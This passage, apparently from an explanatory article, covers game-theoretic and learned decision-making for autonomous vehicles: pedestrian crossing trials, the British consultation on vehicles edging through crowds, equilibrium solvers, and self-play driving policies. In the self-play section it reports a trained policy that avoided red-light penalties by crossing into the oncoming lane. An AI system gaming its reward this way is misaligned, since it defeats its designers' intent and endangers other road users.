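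Camara and Fox later described the crash cost in virtual reality as near infinite, but by the 2019 study's own estimate, participants valued avoiding a crash about 8 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, that makes avoiding a crash worth about 0.16 seconds, far less than in the laboratory. The walkers clearly moved cautiously, but they didn't play the game optimally, so a crash cost fitted by assuming they did isn't very meaningful.

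The 2021 study varied the virtual car's behaviour to find out what people preferred. Most participants did not expect the car to stop in some scenarios, and people can exploit a vehicle's caution only if they expect it. Participants crossed in much the same way in front of a car and a small delivery vehicle. Camara and Fox report that participants preferred a vehicle that decided quickly.

### A real vehicle and 27 pedestrians

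Soni and Fox carried out the first trial of Sequential Chicken with a real AV, a small one-seat vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. The volunteers started 6 to 8 metres from the crossing point and the vehicle about 4.3 metres from it. Every half-second, the vehicle's software checked whether the vehicle and the volunteer were due to reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. If they were, it solved the game and chose full or half speed.

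The vehicle's full speed was only 0.2 metres per second. To match this, volunteers had to take small steps and put one foot on every floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. The software hid pedestrians from the vehicle's own obstacle avoidance so that it would not stop for them automatically. A safety operator in the seat held down a handle and could cut the power by letting go. The volunteers knew about this safeguard and that an emergency stop would count as their "death" and a failed crossing.

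Soni and Fox kept 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments, those in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were in conflict. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The pedestrian slowed immediately in 150 of them (26%). The vehicle hit nobody, but the operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there had been no operator.

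The experimenter started the vehicle closer after each contest the pedestrian won and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produced many close contests, but it also pushed both sides towards winning half of them, so the 57% does not show that pedestrians have an advantage.

The main result is how yielding changed with distance from the crossing point. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded at 4 metres, but nearly all had by the time they reached the crossing point. The model's curve matched theirs closely when the crash penalty was set to 3 seconds. Few pedestrians reached the last metre without having yielded, but almost all of those who did yielded there, whereas the model predicts yielding about half the time.

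| Setting | Fitted cost of a crash |
|---|---|
| Board game, 16 people | About zero |
| Pairs of people walking in a laboratory | About 3 seconds |
| Virtual reality, 2019 study | About 0.16 seconds, taken literally |
| Virtual reality, as the 2022 review describes it | Near infinite |
| Real vehicle, 27 people | 3 seconds |

Three seconds is very little time to give up to avoid being hit by a vehicle, and Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. But at 0.2 metres per second, a collision would probably have done no harm, and the operator was there to prevent one. The model also applies the crash penalty whenever both players are in the same box, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of a near miss. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

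The 3 seconds also may not reflect the pedestrians' own valuation of a crash. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs, so the pedestrians' yielding reveals their crash penalty only if the vehicle has the same one. But the vehicle's software used 100 seconds. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and suggest adapting the vehicle's value in future trials.

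Soni and Fox also didn't compare the model with a rival. Almost any account of walking predicts that people become more likely to give way as a vehicle gets nearer, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence that pedestrians were playing this game. They have made the data available for others to test. The trial shows that the software can run on a real vehicle among people, and that slow walkers facing a slow vehicle behave roughly as the fitted model predicts. Its crash cost of 3 seconds is too low to use on a road. In the worked example, lowering the crash cost from 200 seconds to 3 raises the chance of a crash from ten boxes away from about 2% to 17%.

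### Threats and milder penalties

If the model is right, an AV can get its turn only if it sometimes keeps going when a person might not get out of the way. Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week. If each ride included one contest that began 20 boxes out, a 1-in-500 chance of a crash would mean about 1,000 collisions a week.

Camara and Fox call this an undesirable and unethical solution. They also warn that if an AV killed someone because of such a programming decision, the law might treat the death as premeditated. Human drivers pose a similar threat without anyone planning it, because they are sometimes drunk or distracted, but an AV's makers would have to write the threat into the software.

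Camara and Fox propose replacing a rare, severe penalty with a frequent, mild one. To deter someone who would gain 4 seconds by stepping out, the expected penalty must exceed 4 seconds. A crash equivalent to losing 200 seconds is a sufficient deterrent if it happens more than 2% of the time, and an unpleasant moment equivalent to losing 5 seconds is sufficient if it happens more than 80% of the time. Researchers have suggested horns and jets of water, but Camara and Fox prefer to have the vehicle come uncomfortably close.

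The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones: intimate (up to 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public. Camara and Fox derive similar zones from physics. Suppose a vehicle 1.8 metres wide approaches at 5 metres per second. With a reaction time of half a second and good grip, it needs about 4.3 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 1.3 seconds to cross its path, and the vehicle travels 6.4 metres in that time. When the vehicle is between 4.3 and 6.4 metres away, the pedestrian can't get clear but the vehicle can still stop, so the pedestrian has to trust it to do so. Camara and Fox call this the trust zone. For a vehicle moving at walking speed, the size of this zone matched Hall's social zone to within 4%.

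That match covers only distances, and to use personal space as a penalty, a planner would also need to know how many seconds people would give up to avoid being crowded. The penalty may also fall on the wrong people. Someone who is sure the vehicle will stop may feel little discomfort as it approaches, while a nervous pedestrian with no wish to exploit the vehicle may be frightened. A blind pedestrian, or one looking at a phone, may not notice the threat.

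Safety campaigners object to the idea of AVs deliberately invading people's space to discourage them. In *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles*, Norbury writes for a British parliamentary advisory council on transport safety that AVs must make vulnerable road users feel safe, for example by not passing close to them except in an emergency.

### The Law Commissions' question

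In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether software should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who doesn't move "faces some chance of being injured". They quoted Fox and colleagues' argument that an AV needs a credible threat, and mentioned a fear that a crowd could trap passengers by surrounding the vehicle. They noted that human drivers sometimes edge forward on busy shopping streets. This may be acceptable in some circumstances, but it plainly isn't when people have gathered around a casualty lying in the road, and software may not recognise the difference.

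The Scottish Law Commission reports that of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 were strongly against edging through and about 30 argued for it, mostly with limits. Several opponents pointed out that people who are deaf or blind, or who use wheelchairs, might be unable to get out of the way. Others objected that it would give machines rights equal to or greater than those of people.

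Fox gave the strongest support, replying that a vehicle known to be completely safe would lose every contest. He compared the threat to nuclear deterrence, because it would be carried out extremely rarely. His claim that the vehicle would lose every contest goes further than the evidence from the minibuses, which people deliberately blocked only about once every three hours. He also disclosed that a carmaker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown interest in making its vehicles play these games in a way that fits that image. If carmakers competed to make their vehicles more assertive, pedestrians would bear the added risk.

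Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the vehicle touch someone, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. An AV can edge forward slowly enough to be able to stop. Fox's argument implies that this will work only until people learn that the vehicle always stops. But many people may make room because they can see that the vehicle is waiting for its turn, and the threat of contact matters only for those who would otherwise refuse.

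The Freight Transport Association would allow an AV to edge through people who are moving, but not people who are standing still. Many respondents wanted the AV to hand control to a person inside, which is impossible in a taxi whose passengers can't drive it. Others suggested an audible warning or a route that avoids crowds.

Some respondents proposed making it an offence to obstruct an AV. Britain has never had jaywalking laws, and the commissions thought restricting pedestrians to make up for AVs' shortcomings did not appear justified at the time. They left open reconsidering this if the benefits of AVs were great enough. Officials responsible for rights of way added that most rural roads in Britain have no pavement, so people have to walk in the carriageway. *Related documents* (2024), part of the official notes to the Automated Vehicles Act, lists the consultation as relevant to the Act,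 but that doesn't mean the Act permits a vehicle to edge through a crowd.

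## Computing a decision while driving

As a car approaches a narrow gap, its driver or software chooses how hard to brake, accelerate and steer at every moment, not just whether to go or yield. A dynamic game represents this by letting the players act repeatedly while their positions and speeds change. Solving one takes far more calculation than solving a two-by-two matrix game, and it must be done before the car reaches the gap.

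### Linked optimisation problems

Divide the next few seconds into short steps. Let *x*ₖ be the positions and speeds of both cars at step *k*, and let *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ be the steering and acceleration of cars A and B. Car A's problem, given B's plan, is to choose *a*₁, *a*₂, … to

minimise J_A(*x*, *a*)

subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *a*ₖ, *b*ₖ) and *h*(*x*ₖ) ≤ 0 at every step.

J_A is car A's cost, a payoff with the sign reversed. It usually combines lost time with harsh braking or steering. The function *f* describes how the cars move, and *h* ≤ 0 means they stay a safe distance apart. Car B has the same kind of problem, with its own cost and controls but the same constraint *h*.

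That shared constraint makes this a generalised Nash problem, in which the plans open to each car depend on the other's plan. In an ordinary Nash problem, each player chooses from a fixed set of actions. Car A could previously go at the gap even if B went too, with a payoff of −200. Now, if B's plan puts it in the gap at a certain moment, A may not plan to be there at that moment. The two equilibria in which one car goes remain, but the mixed one disappears because A may not go if there is any chance that B will.

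A shared constraint can also create many equilibria. Suppose that two cars can pass each other if they move aside by a total of one metre, and that each car minimises the square of the distance it moves. If B moves 30 centimetres, A's best response is to move 70, and B's best response to 70 is 30. Every other split of the metre is also an equilibrium, including the one in which A moves the whole distance. Solvers usually select one split by applying the same penalty rate (Lagrange multiplier) for the constraint to both players. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, describe this as a standard convention that keeps the calculation tractable. Identical cars then move 50 centimetres each. If A's squared distance were weighted three times as heavily as B's, A would move 25 centimetres and B 75. Human drivers may divide the distance quite differently.

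### Fixed plans and strategies that react

An open-loop plan is a list of controls fixed in advance, such as "brake for one second, then hold 3 metres per second". A feedback strategy is a rule that depends on the current state of the road, such as "brake if B is still approaching, otherwise go".

Feedback strategies are more realistic but harder to compute. According to *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026), finding an open-loop equilibrium requires solving one optimisation problem per player, while finding a feedback equilibrium requires solving a nested series of equilibrium problems, one for each time step. According to *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (2026), an exact feedback solution is rarely feasible with more than a few variables, which is why Fisac and colleagues solved their long-horizon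 game in advance on a coarse grid.

In an open-loop equilibrium, A treats B's whole plan as given, so A plans as if edging forward won't make B slow down. This resembles the usual method of predicting first and then planning, except that B's predicted path is a best response to A's plan. In a feedback equilibrium, A accounts for how B would react, so edging forward can be worthwhile.

Many planners compute an open-loop plan but solve the game again every fraction of a second, so the AV still reacts to what B does.

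### Iterated best response

The simplest way to solve such a game is iterated best response. A's computer guesses B's plan, calculates A's best response, calculates B's best response to that, and continues until neither plan changes. At the narrow gap, the result depends on the starting guess and on whether the computer updates the two cars in turn or at once:

| Starting guess | Cars update in turn, A first | Cars update at once |
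|---|---|---|
| Both go | A yields and B goes | Alternates between both yielding and both going |
| Both yield | A goes and B yields | Alternates between both going and both yielding |
| A goes, B yields | No change | No change |
| A yields, B goes | No change | No change |

When the calculation updates the two choices in turn, it always settles, but the initial guess about B determines who goes first. An AV programmed to start every calculation by assuming that other cars will keep going will therefore yield.

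The calculation settles because a number called the potential rises whenever one car makes a change that benefits it. The potential is 0 if both cars yield, 6 if exactly one goes and −190 if both go. When one car changes its action alone, the potential changes by exactly what that car gains or loses. The potential can't rise for ever, so the changes must stop. But if both cars switch from yielding to going at once, it falls from 0 to −190.

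Games with such a number are called potential games. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses them because they always have an equilibrium without randomness. Some encounters aren't potential games, such as when one driver wants to overtake and the other wants to block. The first driver wants them to be in different lanes, and the second wants them to be in the same lane. Even if they take turns choosing their best responses, they repeat the same cycle of lane changes and never reach an equilibrium.

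In *PDO-Split*, Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) argue that merging is close to a potential game, because drivers all want to avoid a crash and keep moving, and compete only secondarily over position. Their measure of competition was about 5,000 times higher in simulated racing than in simulated merging. But they wrote the cost functions for both simulations, so the comparison doesn't measure how competitive real drivers are.

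Iterated best response is also slow with whole trajectories, because every turn requires a full trajectory optimisation. It can also divide the avoidance unevenly between A and B. If A's computer starts from a trajectory in which B drives straight on, A moves aside by the whole metre, and B then has no reason to move.

### The iterative linear-quadratic method

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, took a different approach. A game is quick to solve exactly if the vehicles' motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. Real vehicles and costs are more complicated, so the method solves a series of simple approximations:

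1. Guess a strategy for every player and simulate the paths that result.
2. Near those paths, approximate the motion as linear and the costs as quadratic.
3. Solve this simpler game backwards from the last moment, which gives a feedback strategy for each player.
4. Move each strategy a small part of the way towards the new one.
5. Simulate again, and repeat until the paths stop changing.

The new control for a player at time *t* is

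*u*(*t*) = *û*(*t*) − *P*(*t*)[*x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*)] − *ηα*(*t*)

where *û* and *x̂* are the controls and positions from the last simulation, *P* sets how strongly the player reacts to departures from them, and *α* is the correction from step 3. The step size *η* can be as small as 0.01, because a full step often moves the cars so far that the approximation no longer holds. The finished strategy includes reactions. If *P* is 0.3 for B's position and B is 2 metres further forward than planned, A accelerates by 0.6 metres per second squared less.

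The researchers tried 500 random starting guesses for three people swapping places in a narrow hallway. Nearly all the solutions fell into three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In the other five, people came within half a metre of each other, which was possible because the method penalised distances under one metre but did not forbid them. The method is also not guaranteed to converge, and when it does, the result is not always an equilibrium of the original game.

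However, it planned five seconds of movement for two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop.

### ALGAMES

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2019), in *ALGAMES*, built a solver that enforces the no-collision constraint. It computes open-loop plans as follows:

1. Start with every vehicle coasting, a price of zero on the constraint and a small penalty for violating it.
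2. Write down the condition that no small change to a player's own plan would lower that player's cost. Solve these conditions for all the players together, along with the equations of motion, using Newton's method.
3. Raise the price in proportion to any violation that remains, and multiply the penalty by ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the violation is negligible.

In the passing example, with an initial penalty weight of 1, each car first moves 25 centimetres, which leaves them half a metre short. After one increase in the Lagrange multiplier and penalty weight, each moves about 48 centimetres. After a second increase, each moves 49.98 centimetres, and the shortfall is under a millimetre.

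Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran both solvers 100 times on each of six problems, planning five seconds ahead:

| Encounter | Road users | ALGAMES | Iterative linear-quadratic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 2 | 38 ms | 104 ms |
| Merge | 3 | 89 ms | 197 ms |
| Merge | 4 | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 ms | 752 ms |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

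ALGAMES was faster than the older method in every case except the four-car merge, but it was not more reliable. In 1,000 three-car merges with slightly different starting positions, it failed five times and the older method three times. Its failures typically began with a poor starting guess. If the guess has every car coasting, the car behind may drive through the one in front, and the solver can get stuck on a plan in which they overlap.

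Replanning is quicker than planning from scratch. With three road users, ALGAMES updated a three-second plan for the merge 69 times a second on average. The mean update time was 14 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds, so some updates took much longer, and an AV needs a safe plan to follow while it waits for them.

In a later version of *ALGAMES*, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) report that the solver can mitigate the freezing robot problem when an AV merges onto a crowded highway. But in the 2019 merging tests, every simulated car followed the solver's plan, apart from random noise. Those tests show that the solver can find a merge in which other cars make room, but they don't show whether human drivers would do so.

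### A real car and a human driver

In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) tested a solver in an autonomous Renault Zoé interacting with a human-driven car. On a closed track near Versailles, the two cars approached an unsignalized intersection from opposite directions, and both turned left.

For each pair of trajectories, the solver calculates the most that A and B could each gain by changing only their own trajectory, and adds the two gains to get a score. An equilibrium scores zero. At the narrow gap, the score would be 6 + 6 = 12 if both cars yielded, 196 + 196 = 392 if both went, and 0 if only one went. The solver searches for a pair that scores zero with a particle swarm, which is a set of candidate pairs that repeatedly move towards the best pairs found so far.

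In one scenario, the two cars approached at about the same time. The AV predicted that the other car would clear the shared area first, slowed to about 2 metres per second and turned behind it without stopping. In the other scenario, the human driver was further away, so the AV slowed to 3.5 metres per second for the turn and left the intersection first.

The solver's mean time rose from 19.5 milliseconds with 50 candidate strategies per car to 48.5 milliseconds with 160, over 100 runs of each size. The reported score was zero at every size, but the true score may be higher because the solver compares each trajectory with only a random sample of alternatives. At the gap, for example, the outcome where both cars yield would get a perfect score of zero if the sample happened to leave out "go".

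The test shows that a game solver can run fast enough on a real car when there is one other vehicle. It is weak evidence that the game improved the driving. One car had a clear lead in each scenario, and a planner with a fixed forecast might have done just as well, but Naidja and colleagues didn't run one for comparison.

### What more road users cost

The amount of computation grows faster than the number of vehicles because every pair must avoid colliding. In Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, a plan of 20 steps has 80 collision constraints for two cars and 2,240 for eight. The computation ALGAMES needs should in theory rise with the cube of the number of players, so doubling the players from two to four should increase it eightfold. In the table, it rose about tenfold at the intersection and 23-fold in the merge,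 probably because crowded games also need more rounds of calculation.

Newer solvers handle more vehicles. In three experiments with miniature race cars, Zhang, Tsiotras and their colleagues planned for four cars in under 130 milliseconds, six in an average of 120, and eight in under 200. One planner computed the trajectories for all the cars in each race, so no car could choose an unexpected trajectory.

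Speed also reduces the quality of the solution. Most fast solvers look for a local equilibrium, in which no player gains from a small change of plan. A car behind a cyclist may gain nothing by moving 10 centimetres sideways but a lot by overtaking. Many solvers check only that small changes make no immediate difference, which doesn't guarantee that a plan is even locally best. A plan to drive at the exact middle of an obstacle can pass that test, because steering left would help just as much as steering right. Zhang and Tsiotras added a check for such cases and restarted the solver from up to ten random guesses. The solver then found a solution that passed the check in every simulated merge with two to seven cars, and in 98% of those with eight.

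*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) directly tests its solutions. When its solver converged, 93 to 94% of the simulated drivers could not lower their own cost by more than 1% by changing only their own plan, compared with 58 to 60% when each driver planned independently. The solver took 1.9 seconds for two vehicles and 10.4 seconds for four, which is acceptable for a simulator but far too slow for an AV.

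Stopping the calculation early also saves time. Liu and Liu allow only a few rounds of calculation every 0.24 seconds, starting from the previous solution. In a simulated intersection with five vehicles, the errors were largest when the cars were close together, because the game was then changing fastest. Their planner planned 2.4 seconds ahead, which is 36 metres at 15 metres per second. A car at that speed needs about 35.6 metres to stop, given a half-second response time and braking of 4 metres per second squared, so the planner would detect a conflict just as the car had to start braking.

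### When the person does something else

A computed equilibrium includes a prediction of what the other person will do, which may be wrong. AVs usually handle this by replanning often. Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who crossed more slowly than the AV assumed and walked straight ahead without responding to anyone. As the AV kept solving the game from the latest positions, it slowed sharply and moved aside, though it never corrected its estimate of the pedestrian's preferred speed. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues got a similar result with a small robot and two real people, one of whom turned sharply without warning.

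Frequent replanning doesn't correct a wrong belief about who will yield. Suppose A has computed the equilibrium in which it goes and B yields, but B keeps coming. In the next solution, B may still yield, just by braking a little later and harder. Starting from the previous solution saves time but makes this mistake more likely, because the solver tends to stay near the same equilibrium. Zhang and Tsiotras found that starting this way tended to produce poor solutions in tight traffic, so their six-car planner ran two solvers at once from different starting guesses.

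An AV at the narrow gap could likewise compute both equilibria and compare each with B's movements. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in simulations of a robot moving among people. Inferring which equilibrium the people were following helped the robot predict their paths more accurately, and joining that equilibrium improved the outcome for everyone.

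Until the evidence is clear, the AV should follow a plan that leaves both outcomes open. At 10 metres per second it needs 17.5 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from the gap, it has 1.25 seconds to decide. A solver that takes 50 milliseconds can update the decision 25 times in that period, while one that takes half a second can update it only twice. If the AV is still less than 97% sure that B will yield when the time runs out, it should brake.

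B's movements may also fit neither equilibrium, for example because the driver is looking at a phone. The AV should then stop relying on the game and plan around a wide range of paths that B might take. This may bring back the freezing robot problem, but only until B's behaviour becomes clear or B has passed.

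## Driving with a learned policy instead of an explicit game

An AV can run a neural network trained in advance instead of solving a game during each encounter. Some of these networks predict what other road users will do. Others, called policies, choose the AV's actions directly.

The best argument for learning is that a game requires the modeller to choose so many things: the payoffs, the order of moves, how far ahead people reason and which equilibrium they expect. An error in any of these can change who goes first. Sarkar and Czarnecki found that no single model of reasoning fitted drivers in every situation. Recorded traffic reflects all these factors, along with customs nobody has written down. A network trained on enough of it might predict that on a particular street, drivers going uphill wait, even if no engineer knows about the custom.

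### Joint prediction

The simplest predictors forecast each road user separately. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes the result as the product p(s₁)p(s₂)…p(sₙ), where sᵢ is the future path of road user *i*. A joint predictor instead estimates p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), the probability of each combination of paths.

Suppose that in recordings of the narrow gap, A goes first half the time and B the other half, with no crashes or standoffs. Separate forecasts give each car a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying these probabilities implies that both cars go and crash in 25% of encounters, and that both wait in a standoff in another 25%. A joint forecast gives a 50% chance that A goes first and a 50% chance that B does.

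*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) is a joint predictor built at Waymo that works like a language model, with 169 possible small movement steps in place of words. Every half-second, it randomly samples a step for each road user, with probabilities that depend on everyone's earlier steps. Sixteen rounds produce one eight-second future, and repeating the process many times shows which futures are likely. The predicted paths overlapped in 2.9% of cases when road users could respond to one another, compared with 4.0% in a version without interaction.

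### Prediction that depends on the AV's plan

A joint forecast shows which paths tend to occur together, but not who influenced whom. To choose a plan, an AV needs to know how other road users would respond to each option. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains a network to predict other road users' paths given a possible AV path. Such a network can represent the AV's influence, but only if the correlations it learns result from that influence.

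In the narrow-gap recordings, B yielded every time A went, perhaps because A's driver went only after seeing B slow down. A conditional predictor could still predict that B will always yield if the AV goes. If the AV then goes whether or not B slows down, it will also meet drivers who would have kept going. If none of those drivers reacted to the AV, it would crash half the time, and its expected payoff would be −100 seconds instead of the predicted 0.

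Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, warn that conditional prediction can make an AV overconfident about its influence. They propose treating the AV's plan as an intervention, so that the predictor estimates what happens when the AV is made to follow a path rather than what usually accompanies that path.

Seff and colleagues describe an AV stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind moves forward when the car in front does. A predictor given the AV's whole future path may therefore predict that the front car will move if the AV does, and rate driving into it as safe. Their model avoids this error by fixing the AV's steps and letting other road users respond only to steps already taken.

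Showing the predictor the AV's whole future improved its main standard accuracy score by 8.2% over a forecast that ignored the plan, while the version that respects the order of events improved it by only 3.7%. The higher-scoring version is still the wrong one for planning, because the AV's future path contains clues about what the other driver did, which help a predictor but not a planner. Respecting the order of events doesn't remove every false influence, as Seff and colleagues acknowledge, because both drivers may be reacting to something missing from the recording.

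A conditional predictor can also underestimate how much the AV influences other drivers. The predictor in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) correctly predicted that another car would pass if the AV yielded and yield if the AV went. In another scene, it predicted that other vehicles would not react to the AV's plan and would collide with the AV. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) instead simulates the scene step by step, with a learned driver model controlling the other cars, so that they can react to the AV and to each other.

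### Self-play

A policy can also learn by driving among copies of itself, which is called self-play. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. Training repeats these steps:

1. Place up to 150 road users on a map, each with its own destination and payoff weights.
2. Let one network choose all their actions. Each road user observes the others' positions and speeds, but not their destinations or weights.
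3. Adjust the network so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely.

The payoffs reward progress and penalise collisions, harsh movements and running red lights or stop signs. The weights vary between simulated drivers, so some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. Self-play is therefore still a game with incomplete information. Engineers write the payoffs, but training determines the drivers' strategies and, in effect, which equilibrium they reach.

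One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. The policy used no human driving data, but it outperformed the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

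They describe these tests as driving among recorded human drivers, which overstates how human the traffic was. In Waymax, the other cars followed recorded human paths, but the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe gap to the car in front, controlled their speed. In nuPlan, a version of the formula kept them to the centre of the lane. The policy handled traffic unlike its training traffic, but no person in these tests could respond by making room for it or refusing to.

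The policy also averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. For that test, it drove among copies of itself whose payoffs favoured safety, so the figure doesn't show how often it would crash among people.

An earlier study used self-play in a situation much like the narrow gap. Christoph Killing, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in an interview with Tech Briefs. Two cars meet on a street narrowed by parked vehicles, and each can continue, pull over or stop. Each also has a "cooperativeness" value that the other car can't see, ranging from being rewarded only for its own speed to being indifferent to which car goes first. The best policy got both cars through more than 99% of the time, but two highly cooperative cars were slow and indecisive. At the time of the interview, Killing had tested the policy only in simulation and only against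 other AVs.

### Conventions that people don't share

A driving policy needs to share the habits of other drivers, whereas a chess player can win without sharing its opponent's. A policy that coordinates well with its own copies can still clash with other drivers, like the two fleets with opposite rules for a narrow gap. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, argue that self-play can therefore produce effective but "alien" conventions.

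Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They placed two copies of one policy on course to collide where a side road with a stop line met a main road or roundabout. The cars never crashed in the 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines changed which car yielded in only one scenario. The cars had learned to coordinate without using the rule that human drivers would expect them to follow.

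The policy also learned to avoid red-light penalties by crossing into the oncoming lane, which the simulated stop line did not reach. In the CARLA benchmark, it sometimes tried to pass a stationary vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars then braked and remained in a standoff.

Other self-play policies might not fail in these ways. Sisask and colleagues gave no reward for yielding at stop lines, and they trained their policy on 57 years of simulated driving, far less than Gigaflow's 9,500. But more training would not necessarily lead to the human convention if several conventions had equal payoffs.

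One reply is that varied payoffs and traffic force a policy to respond to what other drivers do instead of relying on one convention. Gigaflow's benchmark results support this, though with the weakness that formulas controlled the other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues offer a second reply, which is to add a little human driving. They first train a network to imitate recorded drivers, then penalise the self-play policy for departing from it:

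total loss = self-play loss + λ × (difference from the imitator's action probabilities)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the imitator yields to a car coming uphill 90% of the time, a policy that does the same incurs no penalty. A policy that yields only 10% of the time is penalised for a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.76 from the imitator. If both conventions work equally well in self-play, even a small penalty favours the human one.

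They tested the policies on Waymo recordings in which every other road user repeated its recorded movements:

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions that were the policy's fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation model (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

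Training with thirty minutes of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds, though it left the road more often. It also took longer to finish a scenario, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. On 200 difficult scenarios, the at-fault rate for policies with the penalty rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

As in other tests on replayed traffic, the recorded drivers couldn't respond to the AV. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against the replays, at-fault collisions in that test fell to 0.2–0.3%. But those policies did worse when driving among copies of themselves than the policies trained by self-play with human data.

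*SPACeR* (2025) uses a larger model of human driving to steer self-play in a similar way. It is less certain that self-play itself helps. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training one car among simulated traffic and found no consistent advantage for self-play across six evaluations.

### Learned predictions inside a game

Some planners combine learning with an explicit game. An early example is GameFormer (2023), a neural network that uses ideas from level-k reasoning. It predicts everybody's paths, then repeatedly revises each path in response to the previous round of predictions. The network learns these responses from recorded driving instead of calculating them from payoffs.

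Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, put an existing predictor and an existing planner into one game. Their method, Bayesian iterative best response, works as follows:

1. The predictor gives five possible paths for each surrounding road user, with probabilities that ignore the AV's plan.
2. The planner proposes 128 paths for the AV over the next four seconds.
3. Starting with the AV, each road user in turn gives more weight to paths that do well against the others' current weights. The payoff counts collisions, close passes, progress and comfort.
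4. After ten rounds, the AV follows its highest-ranked path.

Step 3 multiplies each path's weight by e^(*cR*), where *R* is the path's payoff and *c* is the AV's confidence that the game describes that road user. The AV raises *c* when the road user's movements match the game's prediction better than they match the original forecast.

Suppose the AV gives all its weight to going at the narrow gap, the predictor gives B a 50% chance of going, and the payoffs are divided by 100 to keep the numbers manageable. With full confidence, one round reduces B's predicted chance of going to 12%. With a confidence of 0.2, one round reduces it only to 40%, so the AV relies less on B giving way. But if the AV still favoured going after ten such rounds, the prediction would fall to 2%, below the 3% break-even point. The protection therefore depends on the number of rounds and the scale of the payoffs, both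 of which the designer chooses.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the method in nuPlan with a neural network driving the other cars, which is more realistic than a formula. The original planner, SPDM, assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity:

| Planner | Standard driving | Hard scenarios | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM | 88.5 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| Bayesian iterative best response | 87.4 | 75.7 | 70.0 |
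| GameFormer | 78.1 | 62.5 | 38.0 |

The advertised 11% improvement is the gain over SPDM on only 30 lane-change scenarios. On standard driving, the game slightly lowered the score. When formulas controlled the traffic, a modified version of the method scored 84.5 out of 100 on lane changes, compared with 84.1 for SPDM, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the simulated drivers behave.

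Most of the benefit came from the first round. In one set of randomly chosen scenarios, the score rose from 61.9 before any rounds to 89.9 after one and 90.9 after ten. At least in ordinary traffic, responding once to the other drivers mattered far more than getting close to an equilibrium.

The planner did worse when Distelzweig and colleagues replaced the separate predictions with joint ones, scoring 49.4 instead of 55.6 on a separate set of complex scenarios. They argue that a joint forecast already specifies who yields, so the game has fewer outcomes to choose from. But the two predictors were different networks, so one may simply have been more accurate.

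### Decisions by a language model

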